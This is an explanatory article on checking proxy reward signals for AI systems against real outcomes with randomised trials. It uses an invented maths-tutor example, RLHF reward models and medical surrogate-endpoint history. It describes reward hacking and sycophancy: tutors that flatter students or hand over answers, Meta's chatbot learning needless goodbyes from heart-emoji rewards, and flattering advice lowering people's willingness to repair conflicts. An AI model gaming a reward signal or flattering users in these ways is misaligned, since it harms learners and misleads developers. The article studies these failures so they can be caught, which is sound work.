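# Validating proxy reward signals with randomised trials before optimising them

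## Reward signals, outcomes and what a randomised trial adds

Developers usually train or select an AI system on a quick measure, such as a user's rating of a reply, because the result they care about comes late or costs too much to collect. The quick measure is the *signal* (many papers say *proxy*), and the result it stands in for is the *outcome*. Medicine has long made the same substitution. A trial of a heart drug can measure cholesterol, which changes within weeks, instead of waiting years for enough heart attacks to analyse. Medical statisticians learned that a measure can correlate with a disease across patients and still poorly predict a drug's effect on that disease, so they look for evidence from randomised trials before they trust the measure.

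Developers of chatbots, recommenders and tutoring systems can run the same check by changing the system for some randomly chosen users and seeing whether the changes that raise the signal also raise the outcome. AI adds a complication because the developer will then optimise the system against whichever signal passes. Beyond some point, further gains on the signal may stop helping the outcome or start to harm it (overoptimisation).

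### An invented example: the mathematics tutor

The following example is invented. A company runs an AI tutor that helps school students with mathematics by chatting through problems with them. The company wants students to be able to do the mathematics alone, so its outcome is the score on an unassisted test four weeks later. It has three candidate signals:

- the *session rating*, one to five stars, which the student gives at the end of a session;
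- the *judge score*, which a second language model gives after reading the session against a rubric (a written list of criteria);
- *next-problem success*, meaning whether the student solves the next practice problem.

Student ratings, a language model's scores and next-problem success are all plausible reward signals for a tutor, but each could be misleading. Students may give five stars to a tutor that hands over the answer. A language model may give a high score to an explanation that no fourteen-year-old can follow. A tutor can raise next-problem success by setting an easier problem.

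### How a signal becomes a reward

A signal becomes a reward when a training or selection procedure uses it to decide which replies are better. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect people's preferences and fit a *reward model* to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The reward model is needed because a training run produces too many replies to pay people to read them all. It is usually a language model with an output layer that gives a number instead of text.

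When people compare two replies, the standard way to turn their choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. As *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets it out, the probability that a person prefers reply *a* to reply *b* is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

R is the score of a reply. A reply that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons between them. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the choices people made.

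A reward model can be trained without comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot could attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a model to predict the probability that a reply would receive a heart. The tutor company could do the same with five-star sessions.

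A language-model judge needs no human scores at all. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum over the criteria in the rubric:

r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the reply, s the judge's score on criterion c_k, and w_k the weight of that criterion. Suppose the tutor's rubric gives weight 0.5 to correctness, 0.3 to leaving the next step to the student and 0.2 to clarity. A correct and clear reply that solves the whole problem for the student then scores 0.7. With one of the judge prompts in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the judge replaces the sum with a single overall rating from 1 to 10 based on the whole rubric.

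The choice of judge also matters. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges and found that changing only the judge made the results vary substantially. A plain average of the judges' scores did no better than the best single judge. Each combination of judge and rubric is therefore a separate candidate signal.

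The scores are commonly used in two ways. In training, an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely, generally with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In *best-of-n*, which can leave the parameters unchanged, the model drafts n replies to the same message, the reward model scores each, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used best-of-n with four drafts per message on a companion-chatbot app. Going from four drafts to eight lengthened conversations by a further 6.9%, but it doubled the computing cost of each reply, and an extra second of delay shortened conversations by about 3%. They continued to use four drafts. The two methods can also be combined. At Meta, Han and colleagues picked the best of four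 drafts and then trained the model on those picks.

All of this assumes that if the proxy is good, raising the average proxy reward should raise the average true reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and nothing in the training procedure tests whether the assumption holds.

### Why the outcome is seldom the reward

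Time is the main obstacle to using test results as the reward. The Meta training runs made on the order of 10,000 updates, each on a batch of 128 examples, within one or two days. A test that students sit four weeks later comes too late for training at that speed. It also gives only one score per student, after perhaps hundreds of replies, and doesn't show which replies helped.

Online platforms face the same problem on a larger scale. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. All agreed that platforms care most about long-term results but cannot run ordinary experiments long enough to see them. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. At Spotify, McDonald, Maystre and Lalmas (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, had to choose between waiting several weeks for the full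 reward, which slows learning, and using short-term measures that reflect the goal imperfectly. Irvine and colleagues note that to measure whether users are still there on day 30, a company must keep the same group on the same chatbot for all 30 days.

Some outcomes are also rare, such as travel bookings, which most customers of a booking site make only occasionally. Others are noisy, such as the test score used to judge the tutor, which also depends on the student's school and how the student slept. *GenRec* (2026) describes a recommendation system at Netflix and cites "noisy and delayed" long-term metrics as the reason for rewarding the system with steadier proxies learned from historical data.

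Measuring outcomes is also expensive. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested which reward models produce language models that people prefer. They trained one base model separately with each of nine reward models and put the results on a public site where users vote between two anonymous replies. They collected 12,190 votes and stopped at nine reward models because of the expense. The best reward model raised the base model's rating on the site from 1178 to 1216, while four left it a few points lower, within the margin of error. This took a lot of work even though people could supply the outcome on the spot, which they can't do for a four-week test.

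### Why usage data can mislead

A company with no time to wait might instead check last year's records to see whether students who rated the tutor highly also did well on the test. Such a correlation wouldn't show that raising ratings improves test results, because something else may explain both. Students who enjoy mathematics and have free evenings will use the tutor a lot, rate it highly and pass the test, and they might have passed without it. If so, making the tutor friendlier could raise its ratings without helping students learn more.

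Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement among their experts that this bias is to be expected on platforms, and free time is their own example: people with more of it are more active now and more likely to be active later. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, describe a version that is specific to language models. A reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and then rate its summaries highly, so a comparison of average ratings partly compares the readers. In their analysis, a larger log does not cure this. A randomised experiment has to supply the unbiased scores, and the log can then make the estimates more precise. (Their method also replays models on stored prompts and assumes a single exchange, so it would not carry over directly to a tutor that chats back and forth.)

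In the Meta work, Han and colleagues chose the heart emoji partly because it correlated with retention, defined as a user being active 8 to 14 days after first use. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of retention, after adjusting for factors such as the number of prompts that day. In live experiments on ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the observed change in hearts. That is impressive, but it concerns only how well the reward model predicts hearts. The link between hearts and retention still rested on usage data, and adjusting for first-day prompts does not remove every difference between cheerful, committed users and the rest.

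People from two organisations at the workshop said that predictions built from usage data had agreed well with long-run results in experiments, but they knew this because they had the experimental results to compare. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, which Sigerson and colleagues also cite, methods based on usage data often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong.

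### What random assignment changes

*Random assignment* means that chance alone decides which version of the system a person gets. The tutor company tosses a coin for each student to choose between the current tutor and a new one. Each version is an *arm* of the trial. Because the toss doesn't depend on a student's free evenings or liking for algebra, both groups will have about the same amount of each, and of traits that the company never thought to record.

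The *treatment effect* is the average difference made by being assigned to one arm rather than the other. Suppose each arm has 1,000 students, and they average 61 out of 100 on the later test with the current tutor and 63 with the new one. The estimated treatment effect on the outcome is 2 points. Signals have treatment effects too. If the average session rating is 4.1 stars with the current tutor and 4.3 with the new one, the estimated effect on that signal is 0.2 stars.

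A second round of coin tosses would have put different students in each arm and given a somewhat different answer, perhaps 1.2 points or 2.9. The *standard error* is the typical size of this chance variation. If individual test scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, it is

√(20²/1000 + 20²/1000) ≈ 0.9 points.

A *95% confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, here from about 0.2 to 3.8 points. Intervals made this way contain the true effect in about 95 trials out of 100. The new tutor probably helps, but the company cannot tell whether the improvement is trivial or sizeable.

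Han and colleagues give a real example of this calculation. They randomly assigned users to a baseline chatbot or to one of two versions trained with different weights on the predicted heart, with at least a million prompts in each arm. Hearts rose from 0.1% of replies to 0.128% in the more strongly trained version, a relative gain of 28% (95% interval for the difference: 0.0187 to 0.0374 percentage points). The milder version gained 9.7% (0.0007 to 0.0187 percentage points). Both intervals treat every prompt as independent, but the team randomised users, who each send many prompts, so the true standard errors are probably larger. The standard error for the 28% gain would have to triple before its interval reached zero, while an 8% increase would be enough for the 9.7% gain.

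The reported results of that trial show that training on hearts produces more hearts, but not whether it improves retention. The strongly trained version also said goodbye when users weren't leaving, and there is no obvious reason why that would keep them.

Irvine and colleagues went further and measured quick signals and the slower outcome in the same trial. They assigned new users to a chatbot with no reward model or to one of three reward models, and followed them for thirty days. One reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one (a "retry"), and the last whether both would happen. These are the changes relative to having no reward model:

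| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Anyone judging by conversation length would have picked the first row, which did least for retention. The retry rate would not have helped, because it fell by about the same amount in every row. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points, so the order of the bottom two rows is uncertain, but the gap between them and the top row is harder to attribute to chance. This is one experiment from a company preprint that is still missing some numbers, so it deserves limited weight, but its retention results could not have been worked out from conversation length alone.

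A signal can move the wrong way while the outcome improves. *Impatient Bandits* (2025), a later paper on the Spotify approach, found that over 60 days a treatment group had 7% more active days per recommendation shown than a control group, but slightly fewer new discoveries in the short term. A team that watched only discoveries would have dropped the change. In the opposite failure, known as the surrogate paradox, the signal rises and the outcome falls even though the two are positively related.

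### The procedure in outline

For the tutor company, validating a signal comes down to six steps:

1. Fix the outcome, including when and how to measure it, before looking at the signals.
2. Randomly assign students to several versions of the tutor.
3. Measure all the candidate signals and the outcome in the same students.
4. Compare the signals by how well the effects on each one match the effects on the outcome.
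5. Optimise the tutor a little against the best signal, then run the trial again, outcome included, before optimising further.
6. Keep checking after release, because students and tutor will both change.

The first pass is slow because the company must wait four weeks for the tests, but it could then judge many later changes by a signal that takes minutes. The wait seems unavoidable. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a stand-in for a long-run outcome requires at least some long-run experiments, though they think even a few are very useful.

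## When a change that raises the signal also raises the outcome

A trial of heart drugs in the late 1980s showed that a signal can correlate with the outcome and still be badly misleading. The theory that medical statisticians developed for such cases applies to tutors and chatbots with little change.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those patients are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, and it seemed likely that they would also prevent deaths, but nobody had shown this. In June 1987, doctors at 27 centres began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test it. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, they planned to assign 4,400 patients at random to a placebo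 or to one of three drugs: encainide, flecainide or moricizine. The signal was suppression of the extra beats, and the outcome was survival.

The doctors first gave each patient the drugs openly, to see whether any drug suppressed the signal, which was extra heartbeats. By the time of *Preliminary report* (1989), which gave the trial's early results, 2,309 patients had entered this phase, all with at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. The doctors randomised only the 1,727 patients (75%) whose extra beats one of the drugs had suppressed.

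These are the results for encainide and flecainide after ten months on average:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The two drugs multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5), or about one extra death for every 22 patients. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The investigators continued the moricizine comparison until August 1991, when they stopped it early too because of excess deaths. Healio's *CAST Trial* reports that the trial led to a recommendation against class IC drugs, which include encainide and flecainide, for patients with coronary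 artery disease.

The extra heartbeats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them. Doctors who relied on those two facts would have kept prescribing drugs that killed some of their patients.

Cholesterol has been a more reliable signal. Simvastatin, a statin, lowers cholesterol, and it had been on the market for about five years before the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study showed that it also reduced heart disease in patients who already had it. The result is good evidence that cholesterol is a useful signal for statins, but weaker evidence that it is one for diets or other kinds of drug, because a signal that predicts the outcome of one treatment may not predict the outcome of another.

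### Prentice's criteria

In the 1980s, medical researchers often called a measure a surrogate if it correlated well enough with the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition. A measure is a surrogate if a test of whether the treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the outcome. For example, a surrogate for scores on the later test should differ between two tutors if and only if the tutors differ in their effect on those scores. The definition concerns only whether there is an effect, and Prentice thought a rule about its size would be much harder to apply.

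He then gave two conditions that researchers could check. His outcomes were mostly events such as death, so he wrote the conditions in terms of λ(t), the rate at which the event happens at time t among people who have not yet had it. S(t) is the history of the signal up to that time. The first condition is that the signal carries information about the outcome:

λ(t | S(t)) ≠ λ(t)

The second is that, once the history of the signal is known, the arm carries no further information:

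λ(t | S(t), arm) = λ(t | S(t))

A measure that merely predicts the outcome meets the first condition, as the extra heartbeats did. The second condition is harder to meet because it rules out any effect on the outcome that bypasses the signal. Encainide and flecainide apparently had such an effect. (Prentice also had to exclude treatments that change the signal in ways whose effects on average risk cancel out exactly, which he expected to be a harmless restriction in most cases.)

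His main example shows how demanding the second condition is. Some of his colleagues wanted to compare breast-screening programmes by counting diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. For this to work, the definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis have almost no risk of dying from breast cancer. It also has to be narrow enough that, among women with the diagnosis, screening makes no further difference to survival. A definition that meets the first requirement may be too broad to meet the second.

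The tutor company would have similar trouble with next-problem success. The condition requires that students who solved the same share of their practice problems do equally well on the later test, on average, whether they used the current tutor or the new one. If the new tutor sets easier problems, the two groups probably won't do equally well.

Prentice stressed that a surrogate holds only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in a trial of drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. He allowed that a definition of advanced cancer that works for comparing a standard screening programme with no screening may also work for variations on that programme. Still, he was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates, and cited a large trial in which doctors had tried to lower patients' blood pressure,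 smoking and cholesterol. The treated group had clearly better risk factors than the control group, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease did not appear. He suggested that improving risk factors may take a long time to reduce deaths and may never fully undo earlier damage.

Molenberghs (2002) notes that Prentice's criteria are not straightforward to verify and match his own definition only when the measures are binary, such as dead or alive.

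The version now in use is simpler and covers any kind of outcome. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, states it with averages:

E[Y | S, X, T] = E[Y | S, X]

Y is the outcome, S the signal, T the arm, and X the facts recorded about each person before the trial, such as a student's last mathematics grade. E[Y | ...] means the average outcome among people who share the listed values. The condition, which statisticians call *statistical surrogacy*, is that students with the same earlier grade and the same signal have the same average test score in both arms. The values of the signal must also overlap between the arms so that there are students to compare. When both requirements hold, a company can use data from students who have taken the test to learn how scores vary with the signal, then forecast the scores of students who have not. This method, called the surrogate index, is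 common on online platforms.

Checking the condition requires data on each person's trial arm, signal and outcome, and even then the check can miss a failure. In Chen's analysis of an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, estimates that relied on statistical surrogacy were off by 24.9%, yet a test meant to detect such errors flagged a problem in only 11% of random splits of the data. Prentice had already said that data would seldom be enough and that researchers would also need to understand how the treatment works.

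### Why full mediation is not enough

Chen gives a short counterexample showing that statistical surrogacy can fail even under *full mediation*, where the treatment affects the outcome only through the signal. For the tutor company, full mediation would mean that the new tutor improves test scores only by improving performance in practice.

Let T be 0 for the current tutor and 1 for the new one. Let U be an unseen trait of the student, say aptitude for mathematics. The signal S is performance in practice and the outcome Y is the test score, both on an arbitrary scale:

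S = T + U

Y = S + U

The new tutor raises practice performance by 1. Practice performance helps on the test, and aptitude helps a second time because able students also cope better with an exam. T appears nowhere in the second equation, so mediation is complete. The first equation, though, gives U = S − T, and putting this into the second gives

Y = S + (S − T) = 2S − T, so E[Y | S, T] = 2S − T.

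For a given signal, then, the outcome still depends on the arm. Suppose two students both have S = 3. The one with the current tutor has an aptitude of 3 and will score 6 on the test. The one with the new tutor has an aptitude of 2 and will score 5. The new tutor raised the second student's practice performance to match the first's, but did not raise their aptitude, which also affects the test score. Random assignment balances aptitude between the arms as a whole, but that balance disappears once the company compares only students with the same signal.

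The error can be large. In the current tutor's records, a student who is one point higher in practice would score two points higher on the test. The new tutor raises practice performance by one point, so the company would forecast a two-point gain on the test, but the actual gain is one point. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes the same error on streaming services. Viewers' free time affects both viewing and retention, as aptitude affects both practice and test scores, so forecasts based on viewing overstate how much a change will improve retention.

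The signal in this example fails Prentice's condition, a strict test of whether a signal can replace the outcome, but it is still useful. If the company tried several new tutors that raised practice performance by different amounts, each would raise test scores by exactly as much as it raised practice performance. The treatment effects would agree perfectly across trials, although statistical surrogacy would fail in each one. A developer who wants to know whether raising a signal will raise the outcome can therefore check how well the treatment effects agree across experiments (the trial-level correlation), without first showing that the arm carries no extra information.

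### The surrogate paradox

In the aptitude example the forecast had the right direction and the wrong size. The direction can also be wrong. Suppose the company releases a version of the tutor that gives shorter hints. Half of its students are confident and half are struggling. The table shows invented treatment effects, with next-problem success in percentage points and the later test in points out of 100:

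| | Next-problem success | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Confident students | +2 | +0.2 |
| Struggling students | −1 | −3 |
| All students (average) | +0.5 | −1.4 |

The confident students like the faster pace and solve a few more problems, but they would have passed the test anyway. Some of the struggling students get lost. Within each group, the signal and the outcome move in the same direction, and across all students, solving more problems probably goes with higher test scores. Yet the new version raises average next-problem success and lowers average test scores, which is the surrogate paradox.

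The paradox arises because a point of next-problem success corresponds to 0.1 test points among confident students and 3 among struggling ones, but the plain average of the signal counts both groups' points equally. Bibaut and colleagues give an example from streaming, in which a change greatly increases viewing among people who were unlikely to cancel and slightly reduces it among people who were close to cancelling. Overall viewing goes up and retention goes down.

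If the company knows which students are struggling, it can avoid the mistake by multiplying each group's change in the signal by that group's own rate and averaging the results. This gives the correct answer, (2 × 0.1 − 1 × 3) / 2 = −1.4. The modern condition includes baseline facts for this reason. But if the groups differ in something nobody recorded, such as whether a parent helps with homework, the company can't make this correction and will learn of the harm only from the test results.

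### Baker's account of distorted performance measures

So far, a person has chosen the change, such as a drug or a tutor that gives shorter hints. Optimisation instead searches for changes and keeps those that raise the signal, so we need to know what else those changes do.

Economists have studied this question in relation to pay. An employer cannot pay staff directly for everything it values, so it pays them for something it can measure. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its risk, which comes from chance variation in the measure, and its distortion, which is a mismatch between what raises the measure and what the employer values. *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) recounts Baker's example of a school system that gives standardised tests but does not pay teachers according to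 the results. The scores seem informative, but tying pay to them would give teachers a reason to teach to the test, and scores could then rise without students learning more of what the school wants them to learn.

The model behind this is simple. A worker divides effort among several tasks, in amounts a₁, a₂ and so on. The value to the employer and the performance measure are both weighted sums of these amounts:

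value = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + ...

measure = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + ... + noise

If the employer pays for the measure, and effort on every task costs the worker the same, the worker puts effort into each task in proportion to its weight g in the measure. The weights f, which say what the employer values, play no part in the worker's choice. Distortion therefore depends on the angle θ between the two lists of weights, treated as directions in space:

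cos θ = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ + ...) / (|f| |g|)

Here |f| is the length of f, the square root of f₁² + f₂² + ..., and likewise for g. At 0° the measure is perfectly aligned. At 90° extra effort on the measure adds nothing to the value, and beyond 90° it reduces the value. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that if the worker doesn't mind risk, the square of the cosine is the share of the best possible surplus (value minus the cost of effort) that the employer can get by paying for this measure. At 60° that share is a quarter.

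For an AI system, training takes the place of pay, and traits of its replies take the place of tasks. A developer can reduce the noise in a signal by averaging more ratings, but this doesn't change the angle between the signal and the outcome.

### Clarity and flattery

Another invented example shows how a signal can correlate well with the outcome and still point training in the wrong direction. Suppose that two traits of the tutor's replies matter, their clarity and how much they flatter the student. Students like both, and they like flattery more. Clarity helps them learn, while flattery makes them overconfident:

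rating = clarity + 3 × flattery

learning = 2 × clarity − flattery

Among the replies that the tutor gives now, clarity varies a lot (variance 9) and flattery varies little (variance 1), and the two are uncorrelated. The covariance between rating and learning is then 1 × 2 × 9 + 3 × (−1) × 1 = 15. The variance of the rating is 9 + 9 × 1 = 18, and that of learning is 4 × 9 + 1 = 37. The correlation is

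15 / √(18 × 37) ≈ 0.58.

On average, a reply rated one point higher goes with 15/18 ≈ 0.83 more learning. A company that saw this respectable figure in its records might well decide to train on ratings.

Now suppose that training changes the replies along the gradient, the direction that raises the rating fastest. The weights in the first equation show that this direction adds three units of flattery for every unit of clarity. A small step might add 0.1 to clarity and 0.3 to flattery. The rating then rises by 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, but learning changes by 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, compared with the gain of 0.83 predicted from the records. In Baker's terms, the cosine of the angle between (1, 3) and (2, −1) is −1/√50 ≈ −0.14, so the angle is about 98°.

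The correlation looked good because the current tutor's replies differ mostly in clarity. Flattery has three times the weight of clarity in the rating, but it hardly varies between these replies, so it barely weakened the correlation. Training can add flattery whether or not the existing replies vary in it.

The calculation, however, assumes that a unit of flattery is no harder to add than a unit of clarity. Budde shows that Baker's angle gives the right answer only if the tasks are independent and equally hard. In one of his examples, the employer values only the first of two tasks, while the measure counts both equally. Baker's angle gives an achievable share of the surplus of one half. If working on either task makes the other easier, the share rises to three quarters, although the measure and the employer's goals have not changed.

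With the same adjustment, raising the tutor's ratings can also raise learning. Suppose that the ease of changing a trait is proportional to its variance. The most efficient way to raise the rating is then to add three units of clarity for every unit of flattery, and learning rises by 5 points for every 6 points of rating. Under this assumption, the cosine in Budde's general formula equals the correlation, 0.58. Best-of-n selection is close to this case because it can only choose among replies that the model already writes. If the drafts vary in the same way and the traits follow a normal distribution, best-of-n changes clarity and flattery in the same three-to-one ratio. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model pushes training in a similar direction.

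A correlation between the signal and the outcome in existing replies can be the right guide if the features that already vary are also the easiest for optimisation to change, but this isn't guaranteed. It is probably easier to teach a language model to praise every student than to teach it to explain fractions better, even if the current model rarely praises anyone. Usage records don't show which of these changes a training run will produce first.

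### A trial is informative only about the changes it contains

Random assignment does not remove this problem by itself. Suppose the company runs a trial with four new versions of the tutor. Three differ from the current tutor only in how clear their replies are, and the fourth only in flattery:

| Version | Change in the replies | Effect on rating | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | clarity −1 | −1 | −2 |
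| B | clarity +1 | +1 | +2 |
| C | clarity +2 | +2 | +4 |
| D | flattery +1 | +3 | −1 |

With versions A, B and C alone, the effects on learning are always exactly twice the effects on the rating. The company would conclude that the rating is an excellent signal, and for changes in clarity it would be right. It would then train on ratings, and if the training mostly added flattery, students would learn less. Adding more students to the same three arms would make the estimates for clarity more precise but provide no information about flattery. A trial with only version D would lead the company to reject a signal that works well for improvements in clarity.

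Version D is easy to include in an example where the formula for the rating is known. In practice the company would have to guess which traits students reward. Some are obvious, such as handing over the answer or setting easier problems, and the company can build arms that do these things on purpose. Others are hard to foresee, such as the needless goodbyes that Meta's chatbot picked up from training on hearts.

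Using the optimiser to produce some of the arms is more reliable. The company can lightly train one version of the tutor on the rating and another on the judge score, then assign students to these versions and give everyone the later test. These arms contain the mixture of changes that training actually makes, including any that nobody can name. They also make it more reasonable to extend the result from the treatments in the trial to closely related ones, as Prentice allowed, because a little more training of the same kind will probably change the replies in much the same way. With much more training, however, the tutor may start to flatter students once the easy gains in clarity run out, and the first trial would not have shown how that affects learning.

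## Designing a trial that measures signals and outcomes together

Before recruiting students, the tutor company has to decide which versions of the tutor to compare, whether each student keeps the same version, how long the trial lasts, and who sets and marks the test. A mistake in any of these decisions can make a bad signal appear reliable.

### Arms that should raise the signal without helping

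In the flattery example, a trial of clearer tutors alone would have missed the harm. The company should therefore ask how a lazy tutor could raise each signal, and build a version that does it:

| Signal | Cheap way to raise it | Arm to include |
|---|---|---|
| Session rating | Please the student | Praises every attempt and gives the answer on request |
| Judge score | Write what the rubric rewards | Gives longer explanations that echo the rubric |
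| Next-problem success | Make the next problem easier | Always sets a problem one level down |

If students in the praising arm give higher ratings but then do worse on the test, the company has learned at little expense that training on ratings might have taught the tutor to give every student empty praise. If the ratings don't rise, students probably care less for empty praise than the company feared.

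Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a school trial with an arm of this kind. One group of students practised mathematics with GPT Base, which behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which had safeguards to protect learning, and a control group had only textbooks and notes. Everyone then sat an exam without help. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that the trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students and four 90-minute sessions on about 15% of the semester's mathematics. These are the results relative to the control group, as Tech & Learning, an education magazine, gives them:

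| | Practice problems | Unassisted exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +48% | −17% |
| GPT Tutor | +127% | about the same |

Practice performance is close to the tutor company's next-problem success, and here it was a poor guide to whether students should have an AI tutor at all. Compared with students who had no AI tutor, those with GPT Base did better in practice but worse on the exam, and those with GPT Tutor did much better in practice but no better on the exam. Bastani and colleagues found that students tried to use GPT Base, which lacked safeguards, as a "crutch". Practice performance did correctly indicate which of the two AI tutors was better. Students with GPT Tutor scored about 50% higher in practice than those with GPT Base, and about 20% higher on the exam. A company that only chooses between AI tutors might therefore find the signal useful, though the evidence is a single comparison.

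*GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor in Schools Can Improve Learning Outcomes* (2024) describes a trial in which students who did their homework with GPT-4 were more satisfied and more eager to keep using the system. They learned no less than the other students, and in one group they learned significantly more. Satisfaction and learning were both higher in that group and did not clearly conflict elsewhere. But the tutor was designed to help students learn, so the trial can't show whether students would have been just as satisfied with one that did their homework for them.

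### Flattering advice and willingness to apologise

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter their users too much. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 participants, on how sycophancy affects people who want advice about a quarrel.

In the first experiment, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum, whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They were randomly assigned to read an AI reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum. In the second, people discussed a real conflict from their past in an eight-round chat with GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Participants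 then rated the quality of the replies, which was the signal. The outcome was how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves.

In both experiments, people rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, and flattery made them less willing to repair the conflict. The journal version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, adds an experiment that also varied whether people believed that the reply came from a human, which brings the total to 2,405 participants. The effects of flattery, in points on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

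| Experiment | Participants | Rated quality | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute | 804 | +0.64 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, human or AI label | 801 | +0.90 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | −0.49 |

The signal, quality ratings, rose by 9% to 15%, and the outcome, willingness to repair, fell by 10% to 28%. This happened every time, so a developer who trained on these ratings would probably make the advice worse.

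The outcome was a stated intention, though, and nobody checked whether participants apologised. The closest measure of behaviour was a letter to the other person, in which 75% of those who had read the disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering advice. Cheng and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory, and apologising in a survey is easier than apologising in person.

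The experiments also had no neutral arm, because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. As a result, the experiments can't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. In the live chats, nobody had established who was in the wrong. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and for them being less willing to apologise was not a bad outcome. The imagined disputes are better evidence on this point because they came with an outside verdict.

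### Randomising people, sessions or replies

Companies often randomise each reply separately because this gives them a lot of data quickly. This works for questions about a single reply, such as which of two explanations gets the higher rating, but not for outcomes that build up over weeks.

Suppose the tutor company tosses a coin for every reply, and a student receives 200 replies in four weeks. Nearly everyone will get about half of them from the new tutor. The standard deviation of that share is

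√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035.

If a complete switch to the new tutor would raise test scores by 2 points, a student who is one standard deviation above the average share would gain 2 × 0.035 = 0.07 points. Individual scores vary by about 20 points, so the company has no realistic chance of detecting this gain.

Randomising sessions is a little better. With ten sessions per student, the standard deviation of the share is about 0.16 and the corresponding gain is still tiny, at 0.3 points. Sessions also affect one another. If Monday's tutor hands over the answers, the student may struggle on Wednesday with a different tutor, and the company would count the poor session against the wrong version.

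When the company assigns each student to one tutor for the whole trial, the arms differ by the full 2 points. The company can still randomise smaller things within each arm, such as which sessions end with a request for a rating.

Sometimes a trial needs to randomise groups of students rather than individuals, because classmates share answers and a teacher may change the lesson once half the class has an AI tutor. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned whole classrooms. This keeps the trial arms separate, but students in the same class resemble one another and share a teacher, so fifty classrooms of twenty give less information than 1,000 students assigned individually. The analysis has to account for this, and the trial needs more students.

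### Varying the strength and length of exposure

A trial with two arms compares only two amounts of a behaviour. Drug researchers often test several doses, because a drug that helps at a low dose may help no more, or do harm, at a high one. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) applied this design to chatbots that try to form a relationship with the user. Such a chatbot jokes, talks about its supposed feelings and experiences, and shows a personal interest in the user.

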